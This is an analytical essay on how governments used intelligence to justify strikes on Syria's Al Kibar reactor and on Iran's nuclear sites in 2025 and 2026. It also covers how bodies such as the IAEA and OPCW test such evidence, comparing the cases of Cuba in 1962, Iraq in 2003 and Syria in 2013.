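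Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush recalls in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 but did not publicly acknowledge the strike until March 2018 (IAEA, 2025).

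Bush had made his decision depend on the claim his analysts were least sure of. If he had asked only whether the reactor existed, they would have given him the answer Olmert wanted. His choice is understandable so soon after Iraq. It also fitted the action he was considering, since the reactor had never run, and Syria would have had to run it for months, extract the plutonium and build a device before it could hurt anyone. Olmert was more worried about losing the chance to strike before the reactor started up, the same worry Israel had had about Osirak.

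After Syria buried the ruins of its reactor, the White House (2008) said the cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because Syria had broken its obligations by building a reactor without telling the IAEA, so it had something to hide whatever the reactor was for. Suppose an analyst thought it 60 percent likely that the reactor was for weapons. If 95 percent of states with a weapons reactor would bury the ruins, and 80 percent of states with some other illegal reactor would too, the burial raises the estimate only to 64 percent.

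IAEA inspectors visited Al Kibar in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli missiles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to AFP (2026). It could not investigate further until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in late 2024 and the new authorities began to cooperate. In August 2026 inspectors visited several sites, and the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) reports that they excavated Al Kibar.

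The results confirmed the main American judgement. The investigation uncovered about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly as reactor fuel (Murphy, 2026). The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, so if Al Kibar was the same size, Syria had more than enough to start it. In *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, Liechtenstein (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the reactor's technical features made it "very efficient" at producing fissile material. The agency considered the outstanding questions about Syria's past activities resolved (Al-Monitor, 2026).

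That headline goes further than Grossi, who described what the reactor could make. He had established that Syria was building it in secret and that it would have been well suited to making plutonium. Neither fact shows that Syria had a reprocessing plant or anyone designing a warhead. The claim Bush's decision depended on is therefore better supported than it was in 2007, but it still rests on inference.

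Defenders of the Israeli strike can say that this is enough. The reactor was real, the fuel was ready, and Islamic State captured the surrounding region in 2014. They can add that Bush's caution did little harm only because Israel acted anyway. Critics can reply that the United States could have shown the photographs to the IAEA before the strike and demanded an inspection. The strike let Syria destroy much of the evidence, and inspectors took nineteen years to establish facts that a one-day visit to the intact building might have shown them.

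### Iran's weapons work and its uranium

In a National Intelligence Estimate released in December 2007, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, other weaponisation work and secret enrichment, and excluded the enrichment Iran had declared. Many readers overlooked the footnote and concluded that the danger had passed, although the agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping the option of building a weapon open.

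People took a finding about weaponisation as reassurance about material, the reverse of the usual mistake. Bush was more careful, writing in his memoir that he could hardly explain bombing the nuclear plants of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons programme. In 2015 the IAEA reached a similar view of the history. It reported that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear device before the end of 2003, and that the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

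Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, after sabotage at its Natanz plant. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this material, of which inspectors had verified 432.9, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency describes Iran as the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to this level.

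Enriching uranium from 60 percent to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers usually want takes little further work. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent and only four more to reach 90. Before June 2025, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

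In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. These statements are compatible because the first two are about weaponisation and intention, and the third is about material.

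### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). ABC News reported that Western officials suspect that uranium traces found there come from the weapons programme that ended in 2003. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

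Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to weaponise its uranium and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. The claim about weaponisation, if true, was new and contradicted what Gabbard had told Congress. The Arms Control Association says that Israel and the United States presented no evidence of weaponisation before these strikes.

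President Donald Trump dismissed Gabbard's March testimony and said he thought Iran had been very close to a weapon. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce one within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembly, but she did not say it had made that decision. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. When asked that day whether the United States had seen an Iranian order to weaponise, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the question "irrelevant", saying that Iran already had everything it needed.

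Rubio's answer can be defended. If a state can go from a decision to a bomb in six months, a government that waits for proof of the decision may learn of it too late. If intelligence agencies had a 20 percent chance of discovering secret weaponisation in any given month, Iran would have about a 26 percent chance of working for six months undetected. It could also leave its enriched uranium untouched until the last week, so inspectors who came monthly might notice nothing missing. A government that considers an Iranian bomb catastrophic might find that risk intolerable even without evidence that Iran had decided to build one.

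But this is an argument that capability justifies force, and a government that uses it should say so. That government cannot also treat the stock as proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran might have gathered the uranium as a bargaining chip, or to keep open the option of building a weapon later. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and that nine in ten states with that plan would accumulate such a stock, as would half of the states that only wanted leverage. The stock would then raise the probability to 31 percent. That is less than an even chance, but it is a serious suspicion, and would be enough for someone who thinks the stakes are sufficiently high.

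The strikes also weakened the evidence. On 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors cancelled the visit when the attack began, and a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran suspended cooperation in July. By February 2026 inspectors had returned to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, and the other held no nuclear material, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones. The agency could no longer report the size, composition or location of the stock it had measured eight months earlier.

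Whether the attack made a secret bomb less likely depends on how long it delayed Iran and how much it reduced outsiders' knowledge of the programme. For example, if the monthly chance of detection fell from 20 to 10 percent, Iran's chance of working undetected for six months rose from 26 to 53 percent. If the attack also doubled the time Iran needed, from six months to twelve, its chance of finishing undetected was 28 percent, about the same as before the attack. Nobody outside Iran can measure either effect well, so supporters and critics of the attack can each choose figures that favour their position.

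### The case for war in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and began a much longer war. Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild their nuclear program" and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 2025 that, even if Iran decided to build intercontinental missiles, it might need until 2035 or later to have 60 of them.

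Other officials gave different reasons, which the Arms Control Association collected. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield behind which it could pursue a bomb. Rubio said Israel had been about to attack, Iran would then have struck American forces, and the United States acted first to reduce its casualties. An unnamed official told reporters that the nuclear threat was ultimately one of ambition and that conventional missiles were the short-term danger. These reasons are compatible, but they need different evidence. Rubio's, for example, depends on what Israel and Iran were planning that week and would hold even if Iran had no enriched uranium.

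Grossi said on 2 March that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". Asked the next day whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, he said no. His first statement is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because his inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June. They had also been unable to use the wider powers of the additional protocol in Iran since 2021. Just before the war, the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed activity at some of the damaged sites, including Natanz and Fordow, and regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It could not confirm what the activity at the damaged sites was for.

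Gabbard testified again in March. In her written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, she said that the strikes of June 2025 had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild its enrichment capacity. She left this out of her spoken testimony. When Senator Mark Warner asked why, she said she had been running short of time. She also told senators that it was up to the president to determine whether a threat was imminent.

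On enrichment, the part of Iran's nuclear programme that mattered most for a bomb, the written testimony undercut the president's case for the war. The omitted passage did not contradict everything Trump had said, since Iran could have been repairing other parts of the programme and was still digging at a mountain site near Natanz. Her reply about imminence separated a judgement that intelligence officers can inform from a decision that belongs to a president, but it did not tell the public how soon the agencies thought Iran could have attacked or built a weapon.

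The table lists the main claims about both countries. "Conclusion only" means the public saw the judgement but not the intelligence behind it.

| Claim | Who made it | What was shown | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria was building a reactor to make plutonium | US agencies, 2008 | photographs, the design, the lack of power lines | material |
| Syria's plutonium was for weapons | US agencies, 2008, with low confidence | inference from the reactor | weaponisation and intention |
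| Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003 | US agencies, 2007 | conclusion only | weaponisation |
| Iran was not building a weapon and had not authorised one | Gabbard, March 2025 | conclusion only | weaponisation and intention |
| Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent | IAEA, 2025 | measurements of nearly all of it | material |
| Iran was taking steps to weaponise its uranium | Netanyahu, June 2025 | no public evidence | weaponisation |
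| Iran could have a weapon within weeks to months if it chose | Gabbard, June 2025 | conclusion only | timing |
| Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme | Trump, February 2026 | no public evidence | material |
| Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States | Trump, February 2026 | no public evidence | timing |
| Nobody could see a structured weapons programme | Grossi, March 2026 | inspections, much reduced since June 2025 | weaponisation |
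| Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capacity | Gabbard, March 2026, in writing only | conclusion only | material |

The best-documented claim about Iran concerns its nuclear material, and almost nobody disputes it. The claims about weaponisation and timing used to justify an attack came with no public evidence, and the official assessments made public mostly supported the opposite conclusions.

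Defenders of the war reply, without relying on secret evidence, that Iran had no good civilian reason to hold so much uranium at 60 percent, had stonewalled inspectors about its past work for years, and had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. They say a government with that record no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt. Critics answer that the record justifies suspicion and pressure but does not show that time had run out. American and Iranian negotiators had met on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister said that an agreement was "within our reach", and technical talks were due the following week. Iran had reportedly offered to stop enriching for several years, accept broad verification and accumulate no enriched uranium. The offer might have failed or been insincere, but inspections under it would have provided a better check on Iran's activities than anything available since.

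### The argument from a continuing conflict

The United States had to give the Security Council a legal basis for each attack. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), it said it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme. It described the threat as Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", but did not claim that Iran was building one or was about to attack with one. Instead, it argued that Iran's past conduct left "no basis to believe" its claims of peaceful intentions. Even if those claims were not credible, that would not prove that Iran intended to build a weapon. The United States was placing the burden of proof on Iran, much as American analysts had once placed it on Iraq.

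The nuclear programme was less prominent in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026). The United States now said that it was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iran was expanding its missile production to shield its efforts to restore the nuclear programme. It called the new war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that it had described the previous June. It still said that any analysis of imminence had to consider Iran's conduct over decades.

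The State Department developed this argument in a paper of 21 April, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The department stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". It argued that attacks by Iran and the militias it supports had begun an armed conflict in which the United States and Israel could defend themselves. These attacks included more than 100 on American personnel in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in 2024. According to the department, the conflict did not end with the ceasefire of June 2025, because nobody agreed or declared that it was over and all sides kept planning for more fighting. The department also argued that once a state is lawfully fighting in self-defence, it need not show again before each operation that an attack is imminent,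 or that force is necessary and proportionate.

If all this is right, the evidence about Iran's nuclear programme hardly matters to the legality of the February attack. A government that claims to be continuing a war must prove that earlier attacks occurred and that the war has not ended, which is easier than proving that an attack is coming. Rockets and drones leave wreckage, and many people saw the attacks of 2024. Whether Iran was rebuilding its enrichment plants would be secondary, and Gabbard's written testimony could be correct without weakening the legal case.

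The department reasonably argued that if a state lost its right of self-defence whenever it stopped shooting to negotiate, it would have less reason to stop. The department also denied its critics' main complaint, that it was confusing the law on when a state may start using force with the law on how it must behave during a war. The test of whether a conflict has ended, which the department took partly from the International Committee of the Red Cross, determines how long the laws that protect civilians and prisoners apply. It makes sense to keep those protections in place through an uncertain truce, but that does not mean either side may resume a full-scale war during the truce without a fresh justification.

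The department also extended the authority it quoted for not reassessing imminence beyond its original scope. Brian Egan, an earlier State Department legal adviser, was speaking in 2016 about force against armed groups, and only about cases in which a state had already "lawfully resorted to force". The department said that the same principle applies to states. But if the June 2025 strikes were unlawful because no attack was imminent, they cannot count as the initial lawful resort to force, and the argument must rest entirely on Iran's attacks in earlier years. Militias carried out some of the attacks the department cites, and under *Nicaragua* the United States would have to prove that Iran controlled them closely enough to be responsible for their actions.

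Earlier cases do not help the argument much. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice examined each American attack against the incident said to justify it, although both belonged to a long series of clashes with Iran. When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq and Israel had formally been at war since 1948, yet the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The department can distinguish Osirak by pointing out that Iran and Israel had exchanged fire in the preceding two years, while Iraq and Israel had not. The length and nature of the pause in fighting then become decisive, and an eight-month pause that ended with three rounds of talks is a hard case.

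Iran could use the same reasoning. It says that Israel and the United States were the aggressors in June 2025. If Iran had a lawful claim of self-defence then, and the conflict was still going on in February 2026, it also needed no new threat before it fired. Every truce between the two sides is less safe if neither has to show that an attack is imminent before it strikes.

The department kept part of the nuclear argument as a fallback. It said that any test of imminence should consider the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the danger of secret development and the chance of stopping the threat later. It added in a footnote that the last effective moment to defend a population may come before the hostile state has a weapon. This last-window argument restores the need for evidence, because a government has to show that the window is closing.

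Even a state lawfully at war needs evidence about each target. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives and require an attacker to do what it feasibly can to verify that a target is one. The continuing-conflict argument might therefore justify the United States in fighting Iran without proof that Iran was making a bomb, but it could not alone justify bombing a particular tunnel just because the tunnel might contain something nuclear.

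### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Since the war began, inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, so the agency knew even less than in February. The Board again called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance so that the agency could give assurance that no nuclear material had gone missing.

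Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, denied any breach and blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what the Board called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). He is partly right. Iran let inspectors into these sites before the attacks, and its fear that information about them could help its enemies choose targets is not absurd. But the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance the day before Israel attacked in June 2025, for failures going back six years that the attacks cannot explain.

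The Arms Control Association reports that the four Western governments that proposed the resolution said safeguards obligations "are not optional". That is a sound reason for the referral, and it does not require them to show that Iran has a weapons programme. Grossi has said that the size of the stock does not mean that Iran has a bomb. When inspectors cannot account for uranium, that gap in their knowledge is good evidence of a breach and a reason to look harder, but it does not prove that Iran has a bomb.

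The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure and have said that the referral has no legal basis. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Inspectors have never entered Pickaxe Mountain, the site that the United States has threatened most often since July 2026. The mountain, which Iranians call Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about two kilometres from Natanz. According to *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026), Iran began digging there in 2020, after a fire destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and said that the new tunnels would replace the hall. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the tunnels are probably at least 100 metres deep. Grossi says that Iran had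 announced that it intended to carry out nuclear activity there, but Baghaei says that none is taking place.

Satellite images can show tunnel entrances, roads, fences and heaps of excavated rock, from which analysts can estimate how much space Iran has dug out. They can also show when work speeds up. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. The images cannot show what is in the halls. In July the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, assessed from images that the site was not yet operating. The institute did not know when the site might start operating, or whether Iran still planned to assemble centrifuges there.

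The construction is real evidence of a plan to put something valuable underground, but it reveals little about what. A government whose other plants had been bombed would dig deeper whether it wanted to enrich uranium secretly or to protect centrifuge assembly, equipment or commanders. Among earlier tunnel sites, Iran's at Fordow, which it disclosed in 2009 only when Western governments were about to expose them, held an enrichment plant, while North Korea's at Kumchang-ri were empty.

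Israel believes that Iran has stored part of its enriched uranium and some advanced centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, according to Yeung (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*. The IAEA has said that the uranium is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. Neither location is certain. A single lorry could carry the whole stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, which weighs about 650 kilograms in the chemical form in which Iran stores it, excluding containers. Satellites might photograph the lorry without revealing its load. But analysts watch the mountain closely, and the Institute for Science and International Security points out that digging the surviving uranium out of the rubble and moving it there would expose it to attack on the way.

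Trump has described at least three standards for striking the site. Asked in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, he said, "They may have, we don't have it on record", and added that moving them meant nothing without the uranium. "We follow the material," he said. This test is demanding and sensible, because centrifuges need uranium to enrich and the known stock is the quickest route to a bomb. But he had also promised to hit any site where Iranians were "even thinking about nuclear", which would require evidence only of intention. He also said that the area would be hit "probably pretty soon", without saying that the uranium was there.

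By September Trump had introduced a third standard. He said that the United States had noticed "a little activity" at the mountain and would have to hit Iran very hard if it continued, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry called reports of activity baseless. The satellite images contradict the ministry if it meant construction, but they cannot settle whether it was right if it meant nuclear work. Building work alone would not satisfy the test Trump set in July.

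Even with proof that the uranium was in the mountain, it would be unclear what a strike could achieve. Acton thinks bombs could at best collapse the tunnel entrances, which is what the United States settled for at Isfahan in 2025 because the storage areas were too deep. This might delay Iran for months, and any digging to reopen the entrances would be visible from above, but it would not destroy the uranium or reveal how much was inside. A strike that only delays a programme does less good than one that ends it, so it should require stronger evidence, unless there are signs that Iran is about to use the uranium.

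On 4 November Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) still described an attack on the site as a threat and claimed that no available weapon could reach the tunnels. Iranian state media have an interest in saying so, but their account of the site's depth is close to Acton's. An inspector taking swipe samples could learn more about the halls in an afternoon than satellites have revealed in six years, but Iran has so far refused to let one in.

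## Showing the evidence and letting others judge it

Officials who accused Iran in 2025 of turning its uranium into a weapon showed the public no evidence, though they may have had some. How much evidence a government owes others depends partly on what it wants from them. It may need money from its legislature, bases from its allies and other states' help in enforcing sanctions, and nobody can judge such a request without knowing what supports it. The accused state also has a claim to the evidence, since it can answer a charge only if it knows the details. Grotius went further and held that a claimant who could not produce his proofs should not go to war at all. A weaker rule seems more workable. Before a government does something it cannot undo, somebody with no stake in the outcome should test its evidence, which can be done without publishing all of it.

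### The disclosure dilemma

During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs that its drones had taken of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs what outsiders could see, then went back and destroyed the graves. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing intelligence can help to prove that a state has broken the rules, but it can also teach that state, and others, how to avoid detection. The dilemma disappears if the target already knows how the accuser watches it, or would lose too much by changing its behaviour.

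Governments often try to escape the dilemma by publishing their conclusions without the details. Carnegie and Carson argue that this seldom persuades anyone, because the accuser usually has an interest in the outcome and a sceptic would need the missing details to check the claim. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a secret programme at 30 percent, and thinks the accuser would announce one nine times out of ten if it existed and six times out of ten if it didn't. The announcement then raises the outsider's estimate only to 39 percent. Suppose an independent body, which confirms nine in ten true accusations but only one in ten false ones, then checks the evidence and agrees. The estimate rises to 85 percent.

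A government can also show the raw intelligence only to close allies, but it often needs support from other states too. Carnegie and Carson imagine American officials who would trust Britain and Australia with a secret but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

### Giving secrets to an international body

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government briefs a few of the organisation's officials, who store the material securely, have experts compare it with other information, and publish only their conclusions. An organisation with inspectors can also send them to the place the government has named and publish what they find there, so that nobody else needs to see the original secret. The system can work even if some information leaks. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expect a few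 states skilled in cyber-espionage to get into some of its files. The organisation still keeps the information from most other states.

At first, American officials did not give the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal their intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, they supplied information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

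In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the argument on nuclear cases, using new data on the intelligence that states had given the IAEA. They found that when the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The second result is less convincing than the first, because the agency's reforms followed the end of the Cold War, when some states had other reasons to give up nuclear work, and because the fall could also mean that states were hiding facilities better.

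The main weakness of the system is that governments choose what to hand over. They have much more reason to report rivals than friends, and the organisation cannot know what it has not received. Inspectors who depend on one country's tips will tend to look where that country wants them to. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publicise them. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) uses declassified records to show that American leaders concealed other states' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and feared that publicity would lead more states to seek weapons.

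A 2012 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment described Russia's concern that the IAEA might act on bad information and so provide cover for American interference in countries friendly to Russia. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors but considers it critical to verification. The forged Niger documents support both views. American officials held them for months before the IAEA received them and exposed them almost at once.

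### Cuba, Iraq and Syria

Three well-known public accusations differed in how much an outsider could check.

| | Cuba, October 1962 | Iraq, February 2003 | Syria, August 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accuser showed | dated aerial photographs of missile sites | intercepted calls, satellite photographs, drawings | written summaries and a map |
| What others could check | allied governments could study the photographs | inspectors could visit sites, but not question the main source | UN inspectors could test for sarin, but nobody outside could check the intercepts |
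| What happened next | the Soviet Union removed the missiles | invasion, and no stockpiles found | no strike, and Syria gave up its declared stocks |

In his *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* on 25 October 1962, Adlai Stevenson accused the Soviet Union of secretly installing nuclear missiles on the island. One set of photographs showed a site near San Cristóbal as empty countryside in August, with tents, vehicles and new roads in mid-October, and with seven missile trailers and four machines for raising missiles into firing position 24 hours later. Stevenson gave the location, admitted that no warheads were visible at another site, and invited delegates to examine the pictures in detail in a nearby room. He also challenged the Soviet Union to ask Cuba to let in a UN team.

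Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador, called the evidence false, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Time's *United Nations Until Hell Freezes Over* reported that he refused to look at the pictures because Stevenson had shown the UN questionable photographs before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. His objection had merit, because Stevenson had unknowingly presented a bomber that the CIA had painted to look Cuban.

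The photographs of the missile sites were also harder to interpret than people now remember. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, found them baffling and said he "had to take their word for it", meaning the CIA's, according to The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*. The Kennedy administration therefore sent its main allies experts as well as pictures. An account by the CIA's Sherman Kent, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, says intelligence officers went with American ambassadors to brief the British, French, German and Canadian leaders before the president spoke in public. British intelligence officials had been briefed several days earlier, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 29*.

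The presentation helped isolate the Soviet Union, but it was not enough by itself to get the missiles removed. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, the Soviets removed them in exchange for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to dismantle American missiles in Turkey. Disclosure also drew a complaint in a 1963 CIA memorandum, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, that American intelligence had been "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know what mistakes to avoid.

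Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 looked much like Stevenson's. He showed labelled satellite photographs and drawings of mobile germ-weapons factories, and played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. The CIA's director, George Tenet, sat behind him. Powell assured the Council that solid sources supported every statement he made.

Several of Powell's claims failed when people checked them. One photograph showed vehicles at a munitions site, which he took as a sign that Iraq was moving banned weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix told the Council that the movement could just as easily have been routine. Powell quoted an Iraqi officer ordering others to "clean out" certain areas, but in the State Department's own translation the officer told them to inspect the areas. The drawings were the hardest to check because they were based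 on descriptions from Curveball, whom the Council could not question.

Most of the Council remained unpersuaded, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise the invasion. Powell later called the speech a blot on his record. Delegates could not have told from the quality of the slides that Stevenson was right and Powell wrong, but each government's treatment of inspection was a better clue. Stevenson asked for a UN team to visit the sites. Inspectors were already in Iraq when Powell spoke, but they had to leave less than six weeks later because his government was about to invade.

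The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that, after Iraq, winning an American or international consensus for another preventive war would be "close to impossible". The prediction has held up fairly well, but the United States attacked Iran without such a consensus.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Eight days later the British government published a short letter from its Joint Intelligence Committee, which judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, mainly because the opposition could not have carried out an attack on that scale. The American assessment, published on 30 August, expressed high confidence that the Syrian government was responsible. It described intercepted conversations and satellite detections of rocket launches but released neither. The allies'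 published death tolls were also hard to reconcile, since the British letter gave a minimum of 350 and the American assessment gave 1,429.

David Cameron, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 29 August that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible and that members had to make a judgement. His motion promised to wait for UN inspectors to report and to hold a second vote before any British attack. The Commons still rejected it by 285 votes to 272, after a debate in which members repeatedly mentioned Iraq.

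The accusation they doubted was probably true. On 16 September the UN inspectors reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, though they had no mandate to name the attacker. Part of the American case was weaker. Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol calculated in 2014 that the rockets could fly only about two kilometres, too short a range to reach the targets from the centre of government territory, where the American map implied they were launched. Government forces also held ground closer to the targets, so the calculation cast more doubt on the map than on the accusation.

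President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve a strike. Before either house voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Opponents of a strike can cite that result, although the threat of force helped produce it and chemical attacks in Syria continued.

### How the OPCW attributed the attack on Douma

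A joint body of the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for several of the later attacks until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify attackers itself. One OPCW team now establishes whether someone used a chemical weapon, and another, the Investigation and Identification Team, establishes who did.

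The second team names an attacker if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attacker was responsible. The OPCW (2023) says this means having a sufficient and reliable body of information, and calls it the usual standard for international fact-finding. The standard is formally lower than "more likely than not". The team is not a court, cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and leaves the treaty's members to decide whether a state has broken the rules.

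Douma shows how far this process can lag behind events. On 7 April 2018 a gas attack killed 43 people in the town, which Syrian forces were trying to recapture. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors first reached the scene. The inspectors reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The OPCW took until January 2023 to conclude, to the same standard, that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of the gas on apartment buildings. *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use* (Rozei, 2023) reports that this was the fifth Syrian chemical attack investigators had confirmed.

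Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the scene with Western help. They alleged that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, brought in bodies from elsewhere or spread household bleach. In reply, the team pointed to chemicals in the wood at both buildings that form when wood meets concentrated chlorine gas. Traces of the gas were strongest near the cylinders. Nobody had published the chemistry of this reaction at the time, so a forger would probably not have known to imitate it. Videos showed no wounds on the bodies, and the stiffness of the bodies indicated that the victims had died no more than about 16 hours before they were removed from the building.

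A more awkward objection came from Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. His assessment, leaked in 2019, found it more probable that people had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The OPCW answered that he had not had access to all the evidence. Its identification team then commissioned ballistics experts who had never worked on the case, ran almost 80,000 simulations and arranged trial drops. It found the damage to both cylinders inconsistent with manual placement. This finding is a much better answer than the criticism of Henderson's access, because it addresses his argument.

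Russia also held that the treaty's members had no power to create the team, while the OPCW bases that power on their general responsibility under the treaty to oversee compliance. This legal dispute does not affect the chemical evidence. Syria weakened its position by refusing the team access to the site, and in 2021 it reported that the cylinders it had promised to store securely had been destroyed. The attribution has limits, since the team worked from samples that others had collected and keeps much of its evidence confidential. But the team considered rival explanations and gave reasons for rejecting them, so its case seems considerably stronger than its modest standard requires.

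The finding supports what the three governments said in 2018 about who carried out the attack. American officials had also claimed to have significant information pointing to sarin, but the OPCW's evidence indicated only chlorine. The finding also does not show that the bombed sites had any part in the attack, and dropping industrial gas cylinders from a helicopter does not require a weapons laboratory. The OPCW had inspected one of the three sites, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and had seen nothing inconsistent with the treaty.

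### Separating the judge from the accuser

Legislators can refuse to support an attack, and no foreign government can veto their decision. But they depend on the executive for their information. The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators read the full secret estimate on Iraq before Congress authorised force in 2002. In 2026 Gabbard left an inconvenient finding out of her spoken testimony. Leaders can also act without asking legislators first, as Theresa May, then British prime minister, did in 2018 when she ordered the strikes on Syria without a vote and let the Commons debate them afterwards.

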